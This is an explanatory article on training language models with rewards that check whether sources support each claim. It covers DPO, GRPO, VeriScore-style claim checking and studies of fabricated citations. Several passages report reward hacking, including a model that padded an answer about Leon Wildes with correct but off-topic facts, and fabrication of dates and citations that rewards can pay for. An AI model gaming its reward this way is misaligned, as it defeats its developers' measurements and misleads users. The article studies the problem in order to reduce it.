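# Reward models that check grounding and penalize unsupported detail

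## What it means for a reward to check grounding

A language model first learns to predict text from a very large collection of documents. Later, developers have it write answers, give each answer a score, usually called a reward, and adjust the model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A reward that checks grounding goes up when an identifiable source, such as a passage or a retrieved web page, supports what an answer claims. Researchers build such rewards because a model can fluently state an exact date, figure or reference that no source supports.

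Take an invented case. A user asks about a treaty, and the model has one passage to work from. According to the passage, two governments signed the agreement in Geneva in the 1980s. It gives no year and no day. The model's draft reads:

> The two governments signed the agreement in Geneva on 14 March 1987.

An editor has three choices. Keeping the exact date leaves the claim unsupported unless a second source gives the day. Changing the date to "in the 1980s" keeps everything the passage establishes. Dropping the claim removes the date but also loses the place and the decade. This example adapts one that Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) use in *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* to explain a program that makes this choice for every claim in a finished draft. They call the options fine, coarse and omit.

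The fault in the draft is unsupported specificity, meaning detail in a claim that goes beyond what the evidence supports. In this case, the unsupported detail is the day, the month and the exact year. The governments may have signed on 14 March 1987, but the passage gives only the decade, so the date is a guess among some 3,650 days. Strong models also produce such detail. When Huang and colleagues had GPT-5.4 answer 2,280 prompts, about 900 of the 11,705 claims in its drafts lacked support. Their program repairs the drafts without changing the model, whereas training aims to make the model write "in the 1980s" in the first place.

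### How a score becomes behavior

The policy is the language model being trained. It assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and training changes these probabilities. On the treaty question, it might put 80 percent on answers with an exact date and 20 percent on answers with the decade.

In the older procedure, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out before proposing a shortcut, people compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers then fit a reward model, a second model that gives each answer a number, so that the numbers predict the picks. The probability that answer 1 beats answer 2 is $\sigma(r_1 - r_2)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, so a lead of one point means a 73 percent chance of winning. After that the policy writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement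 learning algorithm looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}),$$

the average reward for answers $y$ to prompts $x$, minus a cost. The cost is the KL penalty. It measures how far the policy's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally a copy of the policy from before this stage, and $\beta$ sets its weight. The penalty has two jobs, in the account of Rafailov and colleagues: it keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

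This problem has an exact solution. The best policy gives each answer a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$. Suppose the decade earns a reward of 1 and the invented date earns 0. With $\beta = 1$, the decade's probability rises from 20 percent to only 40 percent. With $\beta = 0.5$ it reaches 65 percent, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it exceeds 99.9 percent. A heavy penalty (large $\beta$) can therefore preserve much of the old behavior even when the reward is correct, while a light penalty makes the policy follow the reward closely, including its errors.

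Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is the shortcut. If the reward determines the best policy, then one can also work backwards and express the reward through the policy, as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when two answers to one prompt compete. So the policy can learn from the pairs directly, with no separate reward model, by minimizing

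$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r \mid x)}\right),$$

where $y_c$ is the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. Each update makes the chosen answer likelier relative to the rejected one, and pairs that the policy currently ranks the wrong way round count for more. The KL constraint survives inside the loss, through the reference model, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) points out. To teach the lesson of the Geneva case, a developer would supply the decade version as chosen and the dated version as rejected. If both answers in a pair carry invented dates, DPO will still promote one of them over the other.

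Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, keeps sampling as training goes on. It comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ answers (64 in that paper), each answer receives a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm turns the rewards into advantages:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

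The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. It also limits how much any one step can change the model, and subtracts a KL penalty. For example, each of four answers to the treaty question gets a reward equal to the share of the two claims, place and time, that the passage supports. The four rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.354.

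| Sampled answer | Supported claims | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed in Geneva in the 1980s | 2 of 2 | 1.0 | +1.41 |
| Signed in Geneva on 14 March 1987 | 1 of 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Signed in Geneva on 2 June 1984 | 1 of 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Signed in Vienna on 9 May 1986 | 0 of 2 | 0.0 | −1.41 |

The update makes the decade version more likely and the Vienna version less likely. It doesn't directly push the two invented dates in Geneva either way, because they score exactly the average. If a third invented date in Geneva replaces the first answer, the rewards become 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and each invented date has an advantage of +0.58. The update then reinforces fabrication, because the group contains nothing better. If all four answers place the signing in Geneva on invented dates, every reward equals the mean and the group contributes nothing to the update. *Reinforcement Learning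 with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) makes the general point that a reward that scores most of a group alike removes that group's contribution, "however many of those rollouts were wrong" (a rollout is one sampled answer).

Two details of GRPO matter for grounding. In the basic version, every token of an answer (roughly every word) shares the same advantage, so training raises or lowers the probability of a well-supported "Geneva" together with that of the date beside it. Dividing by the standard deviation also magnifies small differences in reward. Rewards of 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48 produce the same advantages as those in the table, so a little noise in the scoring can affect an update as strongly as a large difference in reward. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2025) uses a variant that subtracts the mean but skips the division.

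A policy trained with such a reward may learn reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without achieving what the reward was meant to measure. In an early experiment by Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, a model was asked "Who is Leon Wildes?" It identified him as an immigration attorney, gave no further details of his career, and then stated many correct facts about immigration law. Nearly every claim passed the check, though hardly any were about Wildes.

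The KL penalty is the standard way to limit such drift. According to *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025), however, many GRPO implementations set its weight to zero. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) cites earlier work in which the penalty was used but did not prevent reward hacking when the reward's errors were heavy-tailed, meaning a few answers scored far higher than they deserved.

### Truth, support and citation

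Whether a reward can catch the invented date depends on which of four easily confused properties it tests. A claim is true if it matches the world. It is supported by the given passages if they support it, whatever other sources say. Support on the web is looser, since any page that a search could find will do. Correct citation depends only on whether the source that the answer names for the claim supports it.

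*Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives the most careful definition of support. A passage P supports a statement s if an ordinary reader would affirm "According to P, s". The passage need not contain the statement word for word. In one of the paper's examples, a passage that gives George Harrison's birth date, February 1943, and the release date of the album *Wonderwall Music*, November 1968, supports the statement that Harrison was 25 when the album came out. The definition deliberately does not consider whether the statement is true, and the paper leaves the quality of the source to other measures.

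Whether a claim is true and whether the passages support it are separate questions. If the governments did sign on 14 March 1987, the draft is true, but the passage still does not support it. An answer can also be supported but false, as when it accurately repeats an outdated or mistaken document. The annotators who labeled data for *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (Ma, Shi and colleagues, 2025) had a separate category for such answers, "faithful but incorrect". The paper's hypothetical example is imperfect. In it, a document gives 1949 as the year the novel *1984* was published, and an answer gives 1949 as the year George Orwell wrote it. The answer is wrong because Orwell wrote the book in 1948, but a careful checker (the model or program that decides on support) would reject it anyway, since "published in 1949" does not strictly support "written in 1949".

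Support on the web does not guarantee truth either. Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented an eye condition named bixonimania and planted it in blog posts and preprints. The preprints thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise and stated that the whole paper was made up. Chatbots repeated the condition anyway, and a peer-reviewed journal article cited it, as Osmanovic Thunström recounts in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. In April 2024 Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Smithsonian magazine reported. A checker that searched the web could have found support for the invented condition. An answer can also cite its source correctly and still be false, as it would if it described bixonimania and cited one of those preprints.

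The web may also support a claim that the passages given to the checker do not. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) gives an example from SAFE, which checks claims against the short snippets on a search results page. SAFE marked as unsupported the claim that the actor Antonio Gasalla had appeared in numerous plays. Several paragraphs of his Wikipedia page support the claim, but the snippets did not show them.

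A citation can be wrong even when the claim has support. If the model is given a second passage, about the treaty's ratification, and cites it for "in Geneva in the 1980s," the citation is wrong even though the passages together support the claim. A claim with support somewhere on the web can also cite the wrong page. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions, found that almost every citation in the agents' answers led to a real record, but 15.9 percent of the real ones did not support the claim beside them. Other papers may well support some of those claims. The figure is uncertain because a language model judged each citation from title and abstract alone, and a preliminary check by non-expert humans flagged fewer.

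Which of these properties the reward checks determines what the model learns. Suppose the model gives the date 14 March 1987, which is not in the given passage but does appear on some web page. A reward that searches the web will credit the date, even if the model guessed it without seeing the page. A reward that checks only the given passage will not, and will teach the model to leave out a date that happens to be right.

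### Where the check enters training

A developer can run the check before training starts and use it to label preference pairs. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues did this for a DPO baseline. They sampled ten answers to each prompt and scored them with VeriScore, which splits an answer into claims and looks for support in web search results. For each prompt, they kept the pair with the widest gap in support precision, the share of claims that are supported. The two answers had to be within about 10 percent of each other in length, because more factual answers tend to be shorter and DPO would otherwise have trained the model to write short answers. About 3,700 pairs remained. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) instead uses a yes-or-no factuality label to correct existing pairs whose preferred answer is the less factual one. Checking answers before training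 takes little compute because each answer needs checking only once. But the labels cover only answers written before training, so habits that the policy picks up afterwards go unchecked.

A learned reward model can instead check grounding itself. Ma and colleagues trained one that takes a question, documents and an answer. For each sentence of the answer, it first predicts whether the documents support it, then reasons about what that implies, and finally predicts whether the sentence is correct. They trained it on human labels for answers to search-engine queries. It found wrong sentences better than a model trained on correctness labels alone, with an F1 score of 0.34 against 0.32. F1 combines missed errors and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1. Both scores are low, so a policy trained on this model's scores would get credit for many wrong sentences.

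The third option is to run a fixed procedure on every answer that the policy samples during training. VeriScore was too slow for this, at about two minutes per answer, until Chen, Kulikov and colleagues cut that to under five seconds by running its steps in parallel, which made it usable as a GRPO reward. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) later compared using VeriScore as the reward on every sampled answer with using it to choose pairs for DPO. On long answers, the untrained model had a hallucination rate (the share of incorrect claims) of 76.2 percent. DPO reduced it to 66.9 percent. Using VeriScore as the reward reduced it to 51.7 percent, but the model's score on a general test of answer quality fell by 22.8 percent.

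Their own reward reached 45.8 percent with almost no such loss. A second language model compares the whole answer with web pages collected in advance, and the answer earns 1 if the model finds no contradiction and 0 otherwise. An answer can therefore pass even if the pages don't support it. *VERISCORE* (2024) counts a claim as supported only if all its parts are, so the Geneva date fails. But 14 March 1987 does not contradict "in the 1980s", so the draft sentence earns full reward unless one of the collected pages gives the real date.

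## Why ordinary preference rewards can pay for invented detail

An ordinary preference reward reflects only which answers people, or judge models (language models that developers prompt to pick the better of two answers), prefer. It includes no check against evidence. Suppose raters compare "signed in Geneva on 14 March 1987" with "signed in Geneva in the 1980s". They can see at a glance that the first answer is more specific. To find out that nothing supports the exact date, they would have to read the passage closely and perhaps search for another source, which can take longer than reading both answers. A rater who skips this work can't tell an invented date from a real one, so both get the same reward.

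Some arithmetic shows how much checking it would take to change that. Let a share $c$ of raters check the date and reject it, and let the rest pick the dated answer with probability $q$. The dated answer then wins a share $(1-c)q$ of its comparisons, and it gets the higher reward as long as

$$c < 1 - \frac{1}{2q}.$$

If raters who don't check pick the dated answer 70 percent of the time, about 29 percent of all raters must check before the answer that gives only the decade wins more often. If only 10 percent check, the answer with the invented date wins 63 percent of comparisons and earns 0.53 points more reward. Training on that difference with a light KL penalty ($\beta = 0.1$) would raise the share of a policy's answers that give an exact date from 20 percent to 98 percent.

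DeVilling (2025) makes a philosophical version of the argument in *The Polite Liar*, using the example of a model that has no access to shipping records but tells a customer that a package should arrive in three to five business days. DeVilling blames raters who prefer confident, complete answers and mark down "I don't know". The essay reports no experiments, though, and the argument still needs evidence that evaluators favor detail or the look of scholarship and that they seldom check.

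Some projects have instructed raters to prefer specific answers. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (Goren, Galil and El-Yaniv, 2026) names four. Two are chatbot papers, *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020) and the paper on Google's LaMDA (2022), which guided annotators to prefer specific replies because these make a conversation more engaging. In the other two, by Kahl and colleagues (2024) and Sui and colleagues (2025), human raters and judge models had instructions to favor the more specific answer to a factual question. Such instructions sensibly discourage replies that would fit any question, but they also favor "14 March 1987" over "in the 1980s" even when nobody knows the day, unless a separate accuracy rating counts against the date.

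Tests with an answer key can also encourage guessing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that common scoring rules reward a confident guess over "I don't know". If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and an abstention earn zero, a guess at the treaty's date has an expected score of 1 in 3,650, which still beats abstaining. If a wrong answer lost one point, guessing would beat abstaining only when the model was more than 50 percent likely to be right. A preference comparison can reward the guess more than such a test does, because a rater who doesn't check an invented date may give it full credit, while an examiner with the key gives it credit only if it happens to be right.

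### What voters and judge models reward

Citations are a good test of the argument because a reader can count them without opening any. In *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (2023), Liu, Zhang and Liang audited four generative search engines, which answer questions in prose with links to web pages. They found that citations fully supported only about half of the sentences. The systems whose answers seemed more useful to annotators tended to cite less accurately, though four systems are too few to establish a pattern.

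Later evidence comes from Search Arena, a website where users ask two anonymous models with web search a question and vote for the better answer. In *Search Arena*, Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025) analyzed about 12,600 votes and found that answers with more citations won more often. For some 800 conversations, they also had a language model compare each citation with the page it pointed to. Irrelevant citations were associated with winning almost as strongly as supporting ones, with coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29. On the study's scale, a one-unit advantage in either kind corresponds to a rise in the chance of winning from 50 to about 57 percent. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant association with winning. These are correlations, so answers with many citations may have won partly for other reasons.

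Users may prefer detailed answers even when they can't see any citations. Miroyan and colleagues also had users choose between Gemini 2.5 Pro with and without web search, with the citations hidden. Neither version won overall, but users preferred the one with search on factual lookups. Miroyan and colleagues attributed this to the precise figures, dates and names in its answers. Those details probably came from real pages, but users couldn't tell whether they did.

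The effect of citation count is less general than the first result suggests. *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025) reports that it disappears in conversations where both answers cite at least one news source, while longer answers still do better. *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025) describes an experiment that varied the number of citations. Participants trusted answers with one citation more than answers with none, but five citations did not increase trust further. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones.

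Researchers voting on scientific answers are less easily swayed by citations. On *SciArena* (2025), a platform that collects such votes, supporting citations raised an answer's chances of winning and irrelevant ones lowered them. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed 12,249 of the platform's comparisons, adjusting for answer length and content. An answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. Citing a wider range of sources raised its chances by 1.8 points. In a second set of 169 comparisons, the penalty for more citations was 6.5 points, and voters also marked down answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list. Voters in both sets could open the cited sources.

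*OmniScientist* (2025) reports the opposite for answers to research questions. Submissions with more citations consistently scored higher, even when they barely discussed the references. Whether a citation that adds little to an answer raises its score seems to depend on who is judging and how easily they can look up the source. The Search Arena votes are the most worrying for training, because a reward model fitted to them would score irrelevant citations nearly as highly as good ones.

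Judge models could save developers the cost of human raters, but the four that Hou and colleagues tested had no access to the cited sources. On the SciArena comparisons, citing a wide range of sources raised an answer's chances of being chosen by 5.2 to 7.5 points with the four judge models, but by only 1.8 points with the researchers. On the smaller set, the human voters strongly penalized mismatched reference lists, but the judge models did not. Scrambling the words in the references' titles or changing the years did make the models less likely to choose an answer. However, wrong years in the past had a larger effect than years in the future, which are impossible, so it is doubtful that the models were judging whether the references were valid.

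A judge model's written explanation also doesn't reliably reveal such habits. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) found that judge models favored answers labeled as recent or as written by an expert, but almost never mentioned the label in their explanations.

### Fabricated citations before and after post-training

None of this shows that training on such preferences makes a model fabricate. Naboulsi (2026) tested part of that claim in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, registering predictions and analyses before giving any model a question. Kalai and colleagues had named two causes of hallucination: the model can't recall the fact, and scoring rewards an answer anyway. Naboulsi designed the questions to separate the two by experiment, which Kalai and colleagues had not done.

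There were 900 of them, spread evenly over US federal case law, academic literature and medicine, and equally divided among three groups, or cells:

- Known-real questions ask for works that exist and that many others cite.
- Obscure-but-real questions ask for works that exist but have only 2 to 49 citations.
- Unanswerable questions ask for works that don't exist, so any citation is a fabrication.

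A model can rarely recall the right source for an obscure question, and an unanswerable question has no source to recall. If failed recall alone caused fabrication, it should be similar on both kinds of question. Naboulsi predicted that if reward also drove fabrication, post-training (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant) would raise it fastest on the obscure questions.

Twelve checkpoints, or saved versions of models, each answered every question under four prompts, producing 43,200 answers. The checkpoints came from three open-weight families, Tülu 3 (8 billion parameters), Tülu 3 (70 billion) and OLMo 2 (13 billion). Each family supplied a base model, a version after supervised fine-tuning (in which a model learns to imitate example answers), a version after DPO and the final release. One prompt was neutral, one asked for at least two academic citations, one stated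 that admitting uncertainty was better than a wrong citation, and one asked for an equally long answer without mentioning sources. The citations were checked against bibliographic databases and then by a judge model with web search. An answer counted as fabricating if at least one of its citations was false. Naboulsi later added three checkpoints, including a base model from a fourth family, Qwen2.5, and repeated the analysis.

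| Result | 12 checkpoints | 15 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with a fabricated citation, obscure questions, base model to final stage | 4.8% to 56.7% | 8.1% to 44.8% |
| Post-trained models, neutral prompt to request for citations | 34.2% to 73.7% | 35.2% to 74.9% |
| Base models, neutral prompt to request for citations | 9.0% to 0.8% | 11.9% to 10.1% |
| Gap between the two changes | 47.8 points | 41.5 points |
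| Request for citations compared with request for length, post-trained models | +28.4 points | +28.1 points |

The percentages are estimates from a statistical model. They rise steeply with post-training and vary greatly with the prompt. When the prompt asked for citations, fabrication by post-trained models roughly doubled. The length-matched prompt raised fabrication much less, so most of the effect can't be explained by longer answers having more room for citations.

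The three base models in the original group fabricated less when asked for citations, mainly because they mostly stopped citing. Across all four prompts, only 5.3 percent of the OLMo 2 base model's answers contained a citation, compared with 76 percent for the final version. The added Qwen2.5 base model behaved like a post-trained one. Its fabrication rate rose from 47.8 to 71.7 percent when it was asked for citations, and Naboulsi doesn't know why.

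The results did not support the registered prediction that fabrication would rise faster on obscure questions than on known ones. With twelve checkpoints, the odds of fabrication grew by an extra 9 percent per training stage on obscure questions, but the 95 percent interval ran from 2 percent slower growth to 21 percent faster. That design had only a 73 percent chance of detecting an effect of the predicted size, because Naboulsi had planned for 23 checkpoints. With fifteen checkpoints, the chance was 83 percent, and the estimate showed slightly slower growth on obscure questions. The study therefore lacks the result that would best have distinguished reward from other causes.

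The timing of the rise also counts against preference rewards as the main cause. After supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training, the odds of fabrication were already about 10 times those of the base models. They rose to about 17 times after DPO and stayed there in the final versions. Imitating example answers could teach a model to supply references without teaching it which ones exist. Preference training may have strengthened this tendency or merely failed to remove it.

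Plain instruction-following would also explain the response to the prompt. A post-trained model follows requests more readily than a base model does. If it has no real sources available, it can only comply with a request for citations by inventing some, even if no reward ever favored fake ones. The length-matched prompt doesn't test this explanation because it never asks for sources.

Naboulsi also tested whether a reward that ignores whether citations exist would favor the post-trained answers. The test used a simple scoring model trained on four surface features: the number of citations, their format, and how plausible the author names and venues looked. On pairs from OLMo 2, a family not used in training, it scored the final version's answer above the base model's in 86 percent of cases. Among pairs with equal numbers of citations, the figure fell to 52 percent and nearly all of the pairs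 were ties, so the preference came almost entirely from quantity. Because the scorer was trained on model outputs that no human rater had ranked, the result illustrates what a reward based on citation count would do but doesn't show that developers' reward models work that way.

The measurements have weaknesses too. One person, Naboulsi, labeled all the citations used to validate the checking procedure. On 150 of them, the procedure agreed with the labels about 72 percent of the time, after weighting, and caught 78 percent of the fabrications. The procedure had accepted without further review every citation that the databases seemed to confirm. When Naboulsi later had the judge model recheck 6,852 of those citations, it judged 27 percent of them fabricated. The table gives the corrected results. Without the correction, the 47.8-point gap falls to 33.5 points and the 28.4-point difference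 from the length-matched prompt to 12.6. The percentages are therefore rough, but the main effects have the same direction with or without the correction.

Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven". Proving it would take an experiment that changes only the reward during training. The section on claim-by-claim rewards describes a case in which training on a judge model's verdict alone raised hallucination, but that case concerns factual claims in general, not citations.

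### The opposite error: rewarding vagueness

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) found that reward models often score vague answers too high, which suggests that they don't simply reward detail. The study tested four reward models and three judge models on pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature, such as length, jargon or vagueness. For the vagueness pairs, GPT-4o first rewrote an existing answer to touch on many aspects of the topic without explaining any, then rewrote that vague version to be more concrete at roughly the same length.

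In one pair, the question was how language-processing researchers had studied generating clarifying questions. The concrete answer discussed specific types of model. The vague one made a general remark under each of several headings, such as data, technology, assessment and applications. Human judges preferred the concrete answer, but the reward model scored the vague one higher. Across all 100 vagueness pairs, the reward models chose the vague answer about 61 percent of the time and disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs. The judge models also overrated vagueness. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements attract few penalties in training data because they are hard to prove wrong.

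The human verdicts came from three of the study's own authors, who knew the field. The study didn't check whether the details in the concrete answers were true. The instruction to be more precise gave GPT-4o no source, so it may have invented some of those details. If so, the experts preferred answers with invented detail, which is the problem this section began with.

Evaluators may prefer answers that look complete, whether that look comes from invented detail or from many safe generalities. This could reconcile the finding with two things it seems to contradict, the argument about invented dates and the result in FLAME, a 2024 paper on training for factuality, that ordinary rewards favor long and detailed answers. The vague answers in this experiment look comprehensive because they make many broad claims where the concrete answers make a few precise ones. That makes them different from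 a cautious answer like "in the 1980s". An evaluator can see how many topics an answer covers as easily as how many citations it has, but neither number depends on whether the evidence supports the answer's claims.

On the treaty question, such a reward could rank the best answer last. "Signed in Geneva in the 1980s" looks less informative than the invented date, and thinner than a general paragraph on the treaty's diplomatic background, significance and consequences. Neither study tested this directly. A direct test would compare answers to the same question, including an exact but invented one, a coarse but supported one, and a broad but empty one, with the evidence known for each.

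Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models on 1,000 extra pairs in which the rejected answer was vague. The models then chose vague answers about 30 percentage points less often, with almost no change in their scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models. But nothing in those pairs trains a reward model to distinguish real dates from invented ones, so a policy trained on the repaired reward could replace its generalities with fabricated specifics. Penalizing all detail would push it back toward generalities. To favor a supported answer, such as the correct decade, over both vague and invented ones, a reward has to check whether the evidence supports each claim and measure how much of the question the supported claims answer.

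## How an answer is turned into a support score

Most grounding rewards compute the support score in five steps. A program splits the answer into claims, rewrites each claim so that it makes sense alone, finds evidence, has a checker compare the claim with the evidence, and combines the verdicts. Choices at every step can change the score even when the answer stays the same.

The sentence from the treaty draft, "The two governments signed the agreement in Geneva on 14 March 1987," splits into one claim about the place and one about the date. If it were scored as a whole, the unsupported date would make it fail, and a model that got Geneva right would score no higher than one that invented both details. Such mixtures are common. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) found in *FActScore* that 40 percent of ChatGPT's sentences in short biographies combined supported and unsupported information.

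Splitting also makes small errors easier to catch. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) tested a system that asks several commercial models questions about each part of a text. Out of 57 unsupported summaries of news articles, one of those models caught 21 when it read each summary whole, while the full system caught 33. Part of the gain came from consulting more than one model, but eight of the 15 summaries that the system got right and the single model got wrong depended on reading one sentence at a time.

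It is less clear how finely to split an answer. *VERISCORE* reports that the metric SAFE split a sentence calling Longwood House one of the best Napoleonic museums in the world into four claims, including "Longwood House is a place". Adding "Geneva is a place" to the treaty claims would raise the draft's score from one half to two thirds. Some statements also lose their meaning when split, such as the claim that Andrew Johnson's impeachment set a precedent for reserving impeachment for serious misconduct. *TriQua* (2026) found that RefChecker, which reduces text to strict three-part facts, did well on simple biographies but much worse on more complex answers.

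The next step replaces words that depend on context. A search for "the agreement was signed on 14 March 1987" could match any agreement, so the claim must name the treaty and the two governments. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) lists this as a property of a good claim. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026) tested several prompts by comparing their output with claims that people had written for 635 sentences. The best prompt had the model rewrite each sentence as a separate step before splitting it, and reached an F1 of 81.8 out of 100 with Gemini 3 Pro. Prompts that left the rewriting implicit did worse.

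Evidence can be the passages the model received or the results of a search. *VERISCORE* uses the claim as a Google query and keeps up to ten titles and snippets. Annotators found that the first result supported or contradicted the claim only 35.6 percent of the time, and the last one 13.3 percent.

The checker then accepts "in Geneva" and rejects the date, giving the draft a support precision of 0.5. A stricter rule would reward an answer only if every claim passed, but checker errors make that rule harsh on long answers. If a checker accepts 90 percent of supported claims and its errors are independent, an answer with 23 claims, all supported, passes only 9 percent of the time.

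### From FActScore to VeriScore and after

Three metrics set the pattern.

| Metric | Claims it extracts | Evidence | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (2023) | Every piece of information | Wikipedia | Support precision |
| SAFE (2024) | Every piece, then rewritten and filtered for relevance | Google Search | F1@K |
| VeriScore (2024) | Only claims that evidence could settle | Google Search | F1@K |

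Min and colleagues built FActScore for biographies because these contain many checkable facts and Wikipedia covers their subjects fairly well. They defined support relative to a chosen source and gave every fact equal weight. Human annotators gave ChatGPT a score of 58 percent, at a cost of about $4 per biography. An automated version estimated a model's average score over many biographies to within 2 percent of the human result. Mistakes on individual facts can cancel out in such an average, but they cancel less in a reward, which scores one answer at a time.

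FActScore excludes responses in which the model declines to answer, and it does not measure coverage. A model can therefore raise its score by saying little or by declining hard questions. The human version did penalize padding, because facts that annotators marked as irrelevant counted against the answer.

SAFE switched to evidence from the open web and added separate steps to rewrite claims and remove irrelevant ones. These steps were slow, and the relevance filter also removed claims worth checking. VeriScore dropped both steps. It gives the extracting model the neighboring sentences so that it can write self-contained claims, and tells it to skip opinions, advice and fiction. Human raters preferred its claims to SAFE's in 93 percent of comparisons. Without a relevance check, though, VeriScore alone can't penalize an answer like the one about Leon Wildes, which consisted mostly of correct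 facts about immigration law.

SAFE and VeriScore both address short answers with F1@K. If an answer has $|C|$ claims, of which $S$ have support,

$$P=\frac{S}{|C|},\qquad R=\min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right),\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

$K$ is the number of facts expected in a full answer, and VeriScore sets it to the median number that the tested models produced. With $K=10$, an answer with five claims, all supported, scores 0.67. The score rewards quantity only up to $K$ and doesn't depend on whether the claims are the ones the question called for, so it measures coverage only roughly.

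In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) found that the pipeline made about 60 model calls and searches and took around 100 seconds for an average answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims. They replaced it with a single 8-billion-parameter model that reads the whole answer along with search results for each sentence, then lists the claims and verdicts in one pass. They report a 6.6-fold speedup. The model's scores for individual answers correlate with VeriScore's at 0.80, but it reproduced both the claim and the verdict in only 66 percent of cases. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' parallel version of VeriScore keeps the steps separate.

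Small changes to the formula can also determine whether unsupported claims raise or lower the score. In the version that Rajendhran and colleagues give, recall counts all verifiable claims, supported or not. Adding two invented claims to the five supported ones would then raise the score from 0.67 to 0.71, while under VeriScore's formula it would fall to 0.59.

Researchers still use these metrics with newer models. *OpenFActScore* (2025) rebuilt FActScore with open models, and *Only Say What You Know* (2026) runs VeriScore with GPT-5. Other recent work relies less on splitting. *ElementCheck* (2026) checks factual elements within each sentence, partly because the older method's result depends on how the splitter divides the text.

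### How accurate the checkers are

The oldest checkers still in use are small entailment models, which estimate whether a passage implies a claim. They include AlignScore, MiniCheck and HHEM. Vectara has used HHEM since 2023 to rank language models by how often they add unsupported material to summaries. A developer can also prompt a general language model to judge whether the passage supports the claim. In 2026 several companies released decision models, which return a probability for each option in a fixed set and write no text.

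The usual test for checkers is LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, which pools 11 datasets of expert labels on whether a document supports a claim. It reports balanced accuracy, the average of the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. Guessing scores 50. *HalluGuard* (2025) reports a score of 77.4 for MiniCheck-7B, which was released in 2024. By mid-November 2026 the best published score was 79.5, and Hobbs and Hinson got the same score with a system they sell.

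The average hides a large difference in the kinds of mistakes checkers make. Hobbs and Hinson compared their system with the models inside it on a sample of 2,992 claims:

| Checker | Supported claims accepted | Unsupported claims caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision model A | 89.5% | 67.8% | 78.7 |
| Decision model B | 89.0% | 66.6% | 77.8 |
| General frontier model | 79.7% | 79.5% | 79.6 |
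| Full system | 82.5% | 77.5% | 80.0 |

If used to assign rewards, either decision model would reward about a third of unsupported claims. The frontier model would reward only a fifth of them, but would also fail to reward a fifth of supported claims.

Do Rosario and Atef (2026), in *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification*, found a similar contrast when they tested GPT-6 Astra and Jev, a cheap decision model, on 495 claims from the benchmark. The models' balanced accuracies were too close to separate, at 73.8 for Astra and 73.3 for Jev. Astra accepted fewer of the unsupported claims (14.1 percent, against 23.2 percent for Jev) but rejected more of the supported ones (about 27 percent, against 18 percent, calculated from the published counts). Letting Astra reason for longer hardly changed its accuracy.

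The price difference was much larger, at $8.93 per thousand claims for Astra and about 5 cents for Jev. If a GRPO run samples 64 answers to each prompt, with 23 claims per answer, checking one prompt's answers costs about $13 with Astra and 7 cents with Jev, before any search fees. The comparison by do Rosario and Atef didn't include speed.

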